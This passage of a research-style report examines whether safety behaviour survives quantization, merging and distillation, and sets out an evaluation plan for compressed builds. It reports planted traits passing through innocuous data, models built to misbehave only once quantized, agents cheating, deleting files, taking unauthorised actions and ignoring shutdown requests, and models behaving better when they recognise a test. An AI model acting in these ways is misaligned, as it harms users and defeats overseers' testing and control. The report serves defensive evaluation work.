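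The effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). Much ordinary distillation does not meet this condition. For example, DeepSeek's R1 and the small Llama trained on its output come from different base models. Students that are cut-down copies of their teachers, like the Minitron models in UniComp, come closer to meeting it.

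van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect but found it uneven. In their most dramatic case, a Qwen2.5-7B student learned from the numbers of a teacher that favoured Donald Trump. It named Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control student. Ministral-8B showed almost no effect for any trait. Some Qwen students even named their teacher's favourite animal less often than the control student did.

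Van der Weijden and colleagues found the inherited preference for pandas by asking about it directly. Inspecting the training data would not have helped. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred pandas from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than chance.

The original Qwen declined to name a favourite politician in roughly 20 to 25 percent of its replies, and the students with a planted favourite declined less often. Counting refusals would have caught this side effect, but a standard set of harmful requests doesn't ask about favourite politicians. With animals, the share of valid answers fell from about 99 to 50 percent in Qwen students, and the rest were mostly confused replies rather than refusals.

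Asking a model about a trait directly works only if the tester knows which trait to ask about. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that student models often became more likely to express traits related to the teacher's planted trait, as well as the planted trait itself. A tester who knew the teacher's trait might therefore still miss a related one in the student.

It is also unclear how far a favourite animal resembles a disposition. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that such tests do not show whether the student has acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept it favours. A student might say "owl" more often without preferring owls in any wider sense. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the whole effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes less compute than training all the weights. Van der Weijden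 and colleagues also trained their students with LoRA, so their reproduction does not show whether training all the weights would pass on a trait.

### Sycophancy from neutral preference data

The training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published its data and intermediate versions, is a more realistic case. In *preference training*, a developer trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt so that it favours the better one. For about half of OLMo's pairs, the developers took every preferred answer from the large Qwen3-32B and every rejected answer from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. OLMo therefore learned from a larger model's outputs, although this is not distillation in the strict sense.

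Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested OLMo before and after this stage. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then objected to the answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand for a correction. OLMo gave up 12 percent of its correct answers before this stage and 32 percent after it.

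The direction of the preference caused much of the change. When the researchers trained only on the Qwen pairs, the rate was 35 percent. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, it fell to 0.6 percent. They then trained 15 students with different pairs of teachers. The student's rate followed

ln(*s*_C / *s*_R)

where *s*_C and *s*_R are the rates at which the teachers of the preferred and rejected answers cave in. This quantity explained 76 percent of the variation between students. Qwen3-32B caved in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, which gives a value of 3.1, and swapping the labels turns it into −3.1.

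The data gave almost no sign of this. Users made a factual correction in only 11 conversations, and the model never wrongly gave in. Preferred answers agreed with the user's stance slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9 percent versus 6.4 percent). Removing the 60,000 examples that an attribution method linked most closely to the behaviour did not reduce it.

A shared starting model was not necessary here, since the teachers were Qwen models and the student was OLMo. Training on the preferred answers alone, which is closer to ordinary distillation, produced less than half of the increase, so the contrast between good and bad answers mattered.

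Not even every sycophancy test would have registered the change. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three other benchmarks on the same versions of OLMo:

| Test | Before preference training (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer after an objection (Blank and colleagues) | 12 | 32 |
| SycEval: gives up a correct answer under escalating rebuttals | 60.5 | 63.8 |
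| Adopts the user's stated opinion | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| ELEPHANT: protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 83.9 | 87.9 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models acquire most of their sycophancy before preference training. This conclusion still allows for a large rise in one form of sycophancy later in training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that base models already defer to claims in the prompt, whereas the tendency to drop an answer when the user objects mostly appears after later training.

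SycEval also uses objections, so the kind of sycophancy cannot be the whole explanation. Its rebuttals grow stronger over four rounds and end with citations, and OLMo already gave in to them most of the time before preference training. Milder objections may have left more room for an increase. Neither group tested these models for refusal, but an objection to a correct quiz answer contains nothing harmful to refuse.

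### Error with and without a direction

The weight changes from merging and distillation have a target, unlike rounding error, and a rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let *g* be the direction in which changing the weights would strengthen some trait fastest, and δ the change that a transformation makes. For small changes, the trait shifts by about

*g* · δ = ‖*g*‖ · ‖δ‖ · *c*

where *c* is the cosine of the angle between the two. If δ is random noise across *n* weights, *c* is typically about 1/√*n*, or roughly 1 in 89,000 for a model with eight billion weights. A merge that points even slightly towards the trait, with a cosine of 0.001, would shift it about 90 times as far as noise of the same size.

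In real transformations, however, a rounding error may be larger than the change from a merge, and Kaya's experiments suggest that a particular build's error can have a consistent effect on refusal. Experiments with planted traits still support the idea that direction matters. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), removing the direction associated with the teacher's trait from the training data prevented the student from acquiring the trait.

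Zhou and Rodolà similarly found that keeping the largest quarter of a misaligned Qwen adapter's weight changes preserved 74 percent of its broad misalignment, while keeping a random quarter preserved none. Pruning an adapter's small weight changes is therefore unlikely to remove its unwanted traits.

A tester can therefore prepare for a merge or distillation by measuring the traits of the source models and then looking for the same traits in the result. This kind of preparation is rarely possible with quantization. A merged or distilled model could in principle inherit resistance to shutdown, though none of these studies planted that trait in a source model.

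Egashira and colleagues (2024) showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* that someone can deliberately prepare a model that passes tests at full precision but misbehaves once quantized.

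## What developers and distributors test now, and what the rules require

Whether published safety results apply to a compressed file depends on when the model was compressed. Some developers round the weights before the safety evaluation, so they evaluate the file they release. Others round a finished model and publish mostly ability scores for the compressed version.

### Compressed models from their own developers

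OpenAI rounded most of the weights in gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its open-weight models of August 2025, before testing them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that over 90 percent of the models' parameters belong to sub-networks called experts. OpenAI did the later stages of training with these parameters already at an average of 4.25 bits each, counting four bits per weight and an 8-bit scale shared by each block of 32 weights. It also ran all its evaluations at that precision, according to the README file for OpenAI's *gpt-oss*. The 4-bit file is therefore the parent, and OpenAI's results may not apply to any build made by converting it to another format.

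Besides refusal of disallowed content and resistance to jailbreaks, the model card covers OpenAI's tests of social bias (using BBQ), false answers to factual questions, and *instruction hierarchy*, meaning whether the model obeys the operator's system message when a user's message contradicts it. The instruction hierarchy test is the closest to a test of deference to correction, but it measures whose instructions the model follows, not whether it accepts shutdown. The card has no section on sycophancy, deception or shutdown.

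In OpenAI's results, jailbreak scores fail to predict another behaviour. The smaller gpt-oss model, gpt-oss-20b, gave safe answers to 96 to 98 percent of jailbreak prompts, depending on the category, and o4-mini gave safe answers to 97 to 99 percent. But when a user tried to make the model say "access granted" against the system message, gpt-oss-20b resisted 64 percent of the time and o4-mini 92 percent. OpenAI points out this contrast itself. A tester with only the jailbreak scores would have called the two models nearly equal. Because the models had different training, the comparison doesn't show the effect of compression.

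OpenAI also trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests and to perform better in biology and cybersecurity, then checked whether they reached its threshold for high capability. This tests what capabilities a malicious modifier could give the model. Ordinary conversion to another format raises a different problem, because it may change the model's behavior unintentionally.

Meta compressed its small Llama 3.2 models after their first release. In *Introducing quantized Llama models with increased speed and a reduced memory footprint* (2024), Meta wrote that the quantized versions apply "the same quality and safety requirements" as the originals. The post reports quality, speed and memory use but no safety results. The model card, reproduced on a user's page as Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B*, reports separate scores for the quantized versions on knowledge, mathematics, instruction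 following and tool use. Its safety section describes red teaming and other work on Llama 3.2 but gives no separate results for the quantized versions. Meta may well have tested their safety without publishing the results in either document.

Separate results would matter because, according to the card, Meta made the two 4-bit versions of each model very differently. For QLoRA, Meta repeated much of the post-training with rounding switched on, including training on preferred and rejected answers. SpinQuant received no such training. Meta fitted it with 800 samples of Wikipedia text and used 128 samples from the same source for GPTQ. This text contains no refusals or conversations, so by Ferrara's argument, using it does little to protect the weights behind either.

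Quantization damaged some abilities more than others. The SpinQuant version of the 1B model fell only from 49.3 to 47.3 on the MMLU knowledge test, but from 25.7 to 15.9 on a tool-use benchmark. The QLoRA version scored 23.7 on that benchmark. Although both are official 4-bit releases of the same model, a safety result for one would be weak evidence about the other. Kadadekar's largest refusal losses were also in versions of Llama-3.2-1B, compressed with GPTQ and AWQ. Those were different files, but the losses make the missing refusal figures harder to excuse.

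Meta tested whether Llama 3.1 70B and 405B could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and judged that this testing also applied to the smaller 1B and 3B models. That reasoning is sound for abilities, since the smaller models are less capable, but it would be a poor argument for dispositions. Meta warns that systems using smaller models will have "a different alignment profile".

Google has trained its Gemma models to tolerate rounding. For Gemma 3, it simulated 4-bit rounding over about 5,000 training steps and used the unrounded model's probabilities as the target, according to Google's *Gemma 3 QAT Models*. Training a compressed model to match the original in this way is a form of distillation, so it should preserve dispositions as well as abilities, at least on the kinds of text used in training. Google reports that the training cut the increase in perplexity caused by rounding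 by 54 percent. Nearly half of the increase remains, and perplexity is a poor guide to behaviour, as the cache experiments by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou showed.

The Decoder noted at the time that Google had published no updated benchmark results for the quantized Gemma 3 models. In June 2026, Google released versions of Gemma 4 made in a similar way, and its *Gemma 4 QAT models* says that the method minimises quality loss.

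| Release | Reported for the compressed model | Reported only for the parent or the family | Beyond refusal and ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Abilities, disallowed content, jailbreaks | Nothing, since the 4-bit model is the parent | Instruction hierarchy, bias, false answers |
| Llama 3.2, SpinQuant and QLoRA | Abilities, tool use, speed | Long-context tests, safety work | No separate results |
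| Gemma 3, quantization-aware | Perplexity | Standard benchmarks | No updated benchmark results at release |

Chinese developers also release models in 4-bit form. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* describes the model of that name, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as natively 4-bit and calls its savings in time and memory "lossless". That claim may not hold for behaviours the developer has not measured, and the passage gives no figure for refusal or honesty. Because the model is natively 4-bit, there is also no official 16-bit original to compare it with, as with gpt-oss.

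### What distributors pass on

*Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct-quantized.w8a8* (2024), from Neural Magic, a company that published many compressed models, reports that the 8-bit build scores within 1 percent of its parent on six benchmarks. Five measure knowledge, reasoning or mathematics, and the sixth is TruthfulQA. These scores are better evidence than an assurance that quality is close, but TruthfulQA does not separate honesty from knowledge, and scores can differ by 1 percent even when many more individual answers have changed.

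Other pages mainly help users pick a file that fits their machine. A table on the community page *Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct GGUF Models* sorts formats by precision, memory, hardware and best use. It recommends one 3-bit format for "extreme memory efficiency" and warns of low accuracy, but it has no column for any other behaviour. *gemma-4-12b-qat*, a download page from LM Studio, a popular application for running models at home, describes quality close to the 16-bit version as the build's aim, not as a test result.

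Distributors can also republish a developer's safety scores without running a new test. NVIDIA's *GPT OSS 20B Overview* gives safety scores for both gpt-oss models in eight categories of disallowed content. All 16 scores match OpenAI's to the third decimal, and the sentence introducing them is also the same, so the figures are almost certainly OpenAI's. They describe the model as OpenAI ran it, not as NVIDIA serves it, though NVIDIA may have run other checks. For a 4-bit Llama 3.2 build, NVIDIA refers readers to Meta's model card, where the safety section gives no results specific to quantized builds.

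### Checking the version a host serves

A host may compress a model further, compress its cache, or simply run it with the wrong settings. Moonshot learned of such problems from users whose benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking looked wrong. It traced many of them to hosts' or users' decoding settings, and then found wide differences between its own service and other companies'. In response it published a set of six checks, described in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*:

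- whether the host enforces the required temperature and other settings
- reading text in images
- answering questions about images
- long mathematical answers
- tool calls
- a full coding task for an agent

The mathematics check is meant to expose cache faults and quantization damage that don't show up in short answers. It averages 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the AIME 2025 competition. Moonshot's own service scores 98.4 percent. Running the whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, which is affordable for a hosting company but not for most individual users.

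The tool-call check deserves attention because it compares answers item by item. An earlier version of the verifier replays a fixed set of prompts on the host's service and compares each response with one from Moonshot's, as EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains. Let *B* be the number of prompts on which both services call a tool, *H* the number on which only the host does, and *M* the number on which only Moonshot does. The measure of agreement is

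F1 = 2*B* / (2*B* + *H* + *M*)

Suppose two services each call a tool on 500 of 1,000 prompts, but only 450 of those prompts are the same. Their rates of tool use are identical, but F1 is 0.90, so the check would detect changes on individual prompts that cancel out in an average. Few published safety comparisons detect such changes. A separate score measures whether each call has the correct format.

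A host can change a model's behaviour even when its model file is identical to the developer's, by getting the chat template wrong. The template arranges messages into the form that the model saw in training. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer used the verifier to find out why Kimi K2 made faulty tool calls on vLLM, and the main advice was to use a version of the model with an updated chat template.

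None of the six checks measures refusal, honesty or deference to correction. Enforcing the temperature helps indirectly, since refusals become less stable at higher temperatures. But a host could pass all six even if its compressed cache made the model comply with more harmful requests or give in more often to a mistaken user. Moonshot built the checks to find engineering faults, so it is understandable that they don't cover dispositions. The same method could easily be used for these, with a developer publishing its model's answers to pushback or shutdown prompts so that hosts can compare theirs.

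### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission calls this criterion indicative, so it is not a strict cutoff.

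Quantization falls far below this threshold. Meta's model card lists 460,000 GPU hours for training Llama 3.2 3B, 1,600 for the QLoRA version and 2.4 for SpinQuant. Even the QLoRA version, which involved retraining, took about 0.35 percent of the original GPU hours. Merging models by simple arithmetic requires no training. A volunteer who quantizes or merges a model would not normally become its provider under this threshold, even if the model's behaviour changed greatly.

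A developer that compresses its own model keeps its existing duties, because the guidelines treat later development by the same provider as part of the original model's life, not as a new model. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the voluntary Code of Practice sets out how a provider can meet those duties. The Code covers more than refusal, since the sources of risk it says signatories should consider include tendencies to deceive and to resist changes to a model's goals. It also exempts a model from outside evaluation of a risk if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that the company has already assessed. A developer might well claim that exemption for a compressed version, but unchanged average scores would be weak evidence that it qualifies.

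### California

California's SB 53 refers more directly to changed models. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer must publish a report when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The basic report covers matters such as release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of outside evaluators.

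California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) leaves "substantially modified" undefined and requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. Whether quantization or merging counts therefore depends on the developer's framework. A developer could plausibly argue that rounding to 8 bits isn't substantial but merging two models is.

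The law mostly does not cover third parties. It defines a *frontier developer* as someone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on it. A person who downloads such a model and quantizes it does not meet this definition. The threshold also excludes many of the models that people compress today. For example, OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100s to train gpt-oss-120b. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the chip's peak at 16 bits, that comes to 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

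For models above the threshold, the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but only where this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. A powerful agent's loss of deference might qualify, but an increase in flattery or stereotyping almost certainly would not. The law also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This rule could apply to a claim that a compressed frontier model is as safe as its parent, if the claim concerned catastrophic risk.

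An earlier California bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, was clearer about copies. The bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined a "covered model derivative" to include a copy with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning". Quantization fits that wording well, but merging fits less neatly because the models people merge have usually been fine-tuned first.

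SB 53 requires the state to review some of the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists three terms for review, "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "substantially modified".

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) adds that it calls for four layers of controls on frontier models and leaves room for later federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu,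 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves.

The accord's terms are too general to settle whether a compressed build needs its own tests. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, so the accord could affect official builds from signatories such as Google and Meta. It places no commitment on a volunteer who uploads a merge or on a host that has not signed.

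## Which evaluations to run after a model has been transformed

Neither the law nor the White House accord specifies tests for a compressed build, so whoever releases one has to choose them. It makes sense to begin with checks that take minutes and finish with agent runs that take hours, because a badly damaged file then fails before the long runs start. In an invented example, a company wants to release a 4-bit build of its own 30-billion-parameter model, which chats with users and works as a coding agent. The 16-bit parent takes up 60 gigabytes and the build takes up 17.3, or 4.6 effective bits per weight.

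Before testing, the company writes down how much worse each behaviour may get:

| Test | Items and repeats for each model | Largest acceptable worsening |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variation | 500 mixed prompts, which the parent answers twice | None set |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 1,000 requests, half of them borderline jailbreaks | 3 points |
| Refusal of safe requests | 500 requests that sound dangerous | 5 points |
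| Short questions | 3,000, in ten groups of 300 | 3 points in any group |
| Open-ended answers | 1,000 requests | 3 points |
| Honesty under pressure | 1,000 scenarios | 3 points |
| Pushback on correct answers | 400 questions, five replies each | 5 points |
| Unauthorised actions by the agent | 150 scenarios, four runs each | 2 points |
| Genuine requests to stop | 200 recorded sessions, six requests, two moments in each | 1 point |

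The margins are judgements, and another company could defend different ones. The build passes a test if the 90 percent interval for the worsening is entirely below the margin, and fails if the interval is entirely above it. If the interval includes the margin, the company can run more items or withhold the build, but it can't call the result a pass.

A single severe act should delay a release, even if the model's average scores are good. Such acts include deleting a user's data without permission, falsifying a log and disabling the mechanism for stopping the agent. Before the release goes ahead, someone should read the transcript and repeat the scenario, perhaps 50 times each on the parent and compressed models. If the parent does the same thing, compression is not the cause, but the compressed model still shouldn't be released with the access that makes the act possible.

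### The file and its settings

The company records the file's checksum, its effective bits, the compression method and the sample text used. It also records the serving program, cache precision, chat template, system message, temperature and reasoning setting, because each can change the answers even when the weights stay the same.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends locking the versions under test and fixing the number of attempts in advance. A tester who tries each jailbreak ten times will report more successes than one who tries once. The survey also cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

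The parent then answers 500 prompts twice, and its labels change on 10 of them. The build's labels differ from the parent's on 55. This shows that compression changed the labels more than ordinary variation would, but not whether the change is harmful. The company would stop there if the build gave garbled or repetitive replies to more than a few prompts. For a merged or distilled model, the company would also test the source models at this point to learn which traits to look for in the result.

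### Refusal, and judges that disagree

Refusal comes next because the test takes few resources and some transformed models refuse far fewer harmful requests than their parents. The build passes both refusal tests. It complies with 35 harmful requests that the parent refused and refuses 25 that the parent answered, a net worsening of 1.0 point (interval −0.3 to 2.3). It also refuses 18 safe requests that the parent answered and answers 10 that the parent refused, a net worsening of 1.6 points (interval −0.1 to 3.3).

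These counts depend on a judge model, so a second judge from a different developer should relabel both models' replies. If the build passes under only one judge, the company should treat the result as undecided until people have read the disputed replies. Kadadekar flags any build whose keyword and judge counts of refusal differ by 20 points or more, and a gap that large is also a sensible reason to have people read the disputed replies.

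People should read all 88 flipped replies, and also perhaps 100 pairs that the judge labelled unchanged, because a judge can miss changes.

### "Lossless" on which measure?

A 4-bit model often loses almost nothing on tests of knowledge, but many of its answers can still flip while accuracy holds steady, and an agent can make far more errors while its task score barely moves. Developers who want to save money on testing therefore have reason to shorten the ability tests when ability scores are good, but not the tests of honesty or conduct.

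On the 3,000 short questions, the example build's average score falls by only 0.3 points, but in the group about obeying the operator over the user, 22 answers get worse and 8 get better. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in any given group about 1.6 percent of the time, but in at least one of ten groups about 15 percent of the time.

The company therefore tests both models on 1,000 new questions of the same kind. It picked the original group of 300 because that group looked worst, so reusing it would exaggerate the change. On the new questions, 55 answers get worse and 45 get better. The interval runs from −0.6 to 2.6 points, so the build passes.

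### Open-ended answers, honesty and pushback

Short questions give a model little room to volunteer a stereotype or mislead anyone, so the next tests use longer answers. In the open-ended test, 60 of the build's answers are worse than the parent's and 48 are better. The interval's upper limit is 2.9 points, so the build only just passes. The honesty test follows MASK and elicits the model's belief before applying pressure. The build lies in 50 scenarios where the parent was honest and is honest in 42 where the parent lied, and the interval's upper limit is 2.4 points.

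The pushback test uses questions that both models first answer correctly. Under pushback, the parent abandons 12 percent of its correct answers and the build 15 percent. The company had allowed itself one extension of the test, which gives a bad build a second chance to pass, so it uses a stricter 95 percent interval. That interval runs from 0.1 to 5.9 points and includes the margin, so the result is inconclusive. After 400 more questions, the difference is 2.6 points and the interval runs from 0.5 to 4.7. The build passes, but it is more sycophantic than its parent, and the company should report the difference on the download page. The company also needs to test whether the build accepts valid corrections of wrong answers, since a model that never changes its answer isn't an improvement.

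Few distributors have hundreds of good scenarios for such tests, and automated tools can write them. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, released an open-source tool of this kind through Anthropic. The tester describes a behaviour, and Bloom uses language models to do four things:

1. analyse the description and any example transcripts
2. write scenarios that might bring the behaviour out
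3. play the user and any tools in a conversation with the model under test
4. score each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour

Bloom's usual summary measure is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom by giving Claude models ten unusual traits through hidden instructions and comparing each with the same model without the instruction. Bloom separated the two versions on nine traits. On the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model turned out to promote itself about as often as the instructed one.

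The developers also hand-labelled 40 transcripts and compared 11 judge models with these labels. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75, though the developers had refined the judging prompts around these two models' mistakes. The results also depended on which model played the user. For one planted trait, the gap between the altered and ordinary models was about one point when GPT-5 played the user and about six points with the alternatives.

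These checks show that Bloom can detect a strong trait. Compression is more likely to cause a small change in how often a behaviour occurs, and detecting a rise from 12 to 19 percent takes about 415 separate conversations per model. The benchmarks released with Bloom use 100 conversations per suite and three suites for each model and behaviour. Bloom also adapts its conversations to the model under test, so by default the parent and transformed models won't get identical prompts. Its fixed mode for single questions suits a paired comparison better.

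### What the agent does on the way to finishing

For every run, the agent test records whether the agent finished the task and whether it did anything it had no permission to do. Most of the second check can be done using software logs, without a judge.

In the example, the parent finishes 61 percent of the tasks and the build finishes 60 percent. But the parent takes an unauthorised action in 18 of 600 runs and the build does so in 48, a rise of five percentage points. The four runs of each scenario are not independent, so the company calculates the difference for each scenario and then calculates the interval from those 150 differences. If they have a standard deviation of 19 points, the interval runs from 2.4 to 7.6 points, and the build fails because the whole interval is above the two-point margin.

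In most of the 48 runs, the model overwrote files without getting the confirmation that the system message required. A host could make its software require that confirmation regardless of what the model does. A company that publishes the weights can't enforce this, and a warning on the download page won't stop anyone from running the build as an agent.

The company therefore makes another build, with the attention layers at higher precision. It has 4.9 effective bits and takes up 18.4 gigabytes, but would still be labelled "4-bit". Because it is a different file, the company repeats all the earlier tests, although it can reuse the parent's stored answers. Suppose the new build passes them and takes unauthorised actions in 20 of 600 runs. With a standard deviation of 12 points, the upper limit is 1.9 points, so the build narrowly passes.

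Ready-made agent suites could supply some of the scenarios. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks, including tests of sycophancy and of *reward hacking*, or cheating to complete an ordinary task. The cheating score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was still using.

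GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and the four open-weight models in 16.6 to 44.1 percent. People mostly compress open-weight models, so many builds start from a parent that already cheats fairly often. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a published interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so a test of that size could easily miss a build that cheats twice as often as its parent.

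Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but this means a distributor can't run the benchmark on a new build without the company's help. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) is a public alternative. It plants detectable cheats in Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks, so software can count how often an agent uses them without relying on a judge, though it can't count any other cheats.

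When a test has no planted cheat, a monitoring model has to search the logs for cheating. The UK AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or if the rules explicitly prohibit it. The institute checked its monitor against examples that people had identified, and it treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Like a refusal detector, a monitor can also distort the comparison between two models if it catches a larger share of cases in one than in the other, for example because one model is clumsier and cheats more visibly.

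### Requests to stop

A transformed model that will act as an agent also needs a test of whether it defers to correction. ShutdownMod can insert shutdown requests into recorded sessions, and these should vary in both wording and timing. For example, Biyani and colleagues found that Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 21.6 percent of requests made early in Terminal-Bench sessions and 2.9 percent of those made near the end.

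In the example, the parent ignores or rejects 24 of 2,400 genuine requests and the new build 31. With a standard deviation of 5 points over the 200 sessions, the interval has an upper limit of 0.9 points, just inside the margin. That margin still allows a rate of 1 percent to double. Halving the margin would take roughly four times as many sessions, and a company whose agents control something important should run them.

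The company also hides 100 stop requests in files that the agent reads. The agent should ignore these requests. The parent stops for 20 of them and the build for 24, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Someone then reads the 31 failures. If in every case the agent only finished a nearly complete task, the company can release the build with the rate on its page. If the agent tried to block the request or hide that it was still working, the company would stop the release under the rule for severe acts.

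### Searching for changes nobody listed

Each test in the plan looks for a behaviour someone thought of beforehand. Petri, an open-source auditing tool, searches more broadly. A tester gives an "auditor" model a short description of a situation, called a seed. The auditor plays the user and simulates the tools over several turns, and can go back and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on many dimensions, such as deception and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic created Petri and has since handed its development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, whose *Inspect Petri* comes with over 170 seeds.

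Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds on each model with two auditors, and three judges scored every transcript. That gave 1,086 scores per model but only 362 conversations, spread over many behaviours. The scores also depend on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour, so they are mainly useful for comparing models. Petri is best used on a build to find suspicious cases, which a larger and more targeted test can then count.

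There is some evidence that audits of this general kind find serious problems. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's methods on models trained to sabotage the company openly. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two benign models. Three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37 percent, and an open saboteur is much easier to detect than a build that lies slightly more often than its parent.

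Persona vectors offer a cheaper signal from inside the network. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers start from a plain description of a trait and produce responses with and without it. The vector is the difference between the average activations in the two groups:

*v* = mean(*h* with the trait) − mean(*h* without it)

A tester could feed the same text to parent and build and calculate how far the build's activations have moved along that direction:

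shift = mean[(*h* of the build − *h* of the parent) · *v*] / ‖*v*‖

An 8-bit build would provide a baseline for small, ordinary shifts. The calculation needs access to the weights and doesn't work directly for a distilled student whose layers differ in size from the parent's.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found persona vectors informative at many stages of training, but it covered only four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) and scored them with a judge model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used persona vectors to audit open-weight models, but leaves open whether its map of their traits applies to other models or still holds after fine-tuning.

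A large shift along a sycophancy vector is a good reason to lengthen the pushback test. The test is still worth running when the shift is small, because the refusal direction hardly moved even in builds that had lost most of their refusals.

Persona vectors can also change behaviour, so they could be used to repair a build. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that they may be partly entangled with refusal. Using them during fine-tuning mostly improved safety, except for sycophancy in Llama. Repairing a build with persona vectors creates a new build, so its refusals need to be tested again.

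### Models that recognise a test

Many capable models can tell when someone is testing them, and may behave better as a result. This could hide a bad disposition in parent and build alike. It can also distort the comparison between them. Let *a* be the share of tests that a model recognises, *r* its rate of misconduct when it recognises the test and *u* its rate when it doesn't. Then

measured rate = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*

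Suppose both models misbehave 1 percent of the time when they recognise a test (*r*) and 9 percent of the time when they don't (*u*). A parent that recognises half of the tests will misbehave in 5 percent of them, and a compressed build that recognises only a quarter will misbehave in 7 percent. Compression has made the build worse at recognising tests, which looks like worse conduct, although both models would misbehave 9 percent of the time with real users.

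Anthropic rewrote Petri's seeds and added a classifier that made the auditor revise unrealistic messages, so that models would be less likely to recognise that they were being tested. The two changes together cut recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3 percent, compared with 21.7 percent for the new seeds alone and 37.2 percent for the classifier alone. These figures cover only cases in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. The changes also made opportunities for misconduct less obvious, and some models missed them, so a lower rate of unprompted action did not always mean better behaviour.

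Some clues that a model is being tested come from the task itself, such as unusual authority or access to secrets, and a tester can't remove them without removing the test. Others come from the surroundings, and using real material can make those less obvious. Dish, an add-on to Petri, runs tests with the system message and agent software that the model has in use. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were less likely to recognise shutdown tests built from real developers' sessions than tests built from benchmarks. Testers should at least record how often the parent and the build mention being tested. If those rates differ, testers should run further tests before attributing a difference in behaviour to disposition.

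### Too many builds, and who tests them

In the example, each model produces about 20,000 short replies and 600 agent runs. At 400 tokens per reply and 20,000 per run, that is 20 million tokens, which a server generating 1,500 tokens a second can produce in less than four hours. Reading takes longer, since someone who spends three minutes on each of 600 changed replies and logs needs 30 hours. A distributor with dozens of builds of every model can't do that much work for each file.

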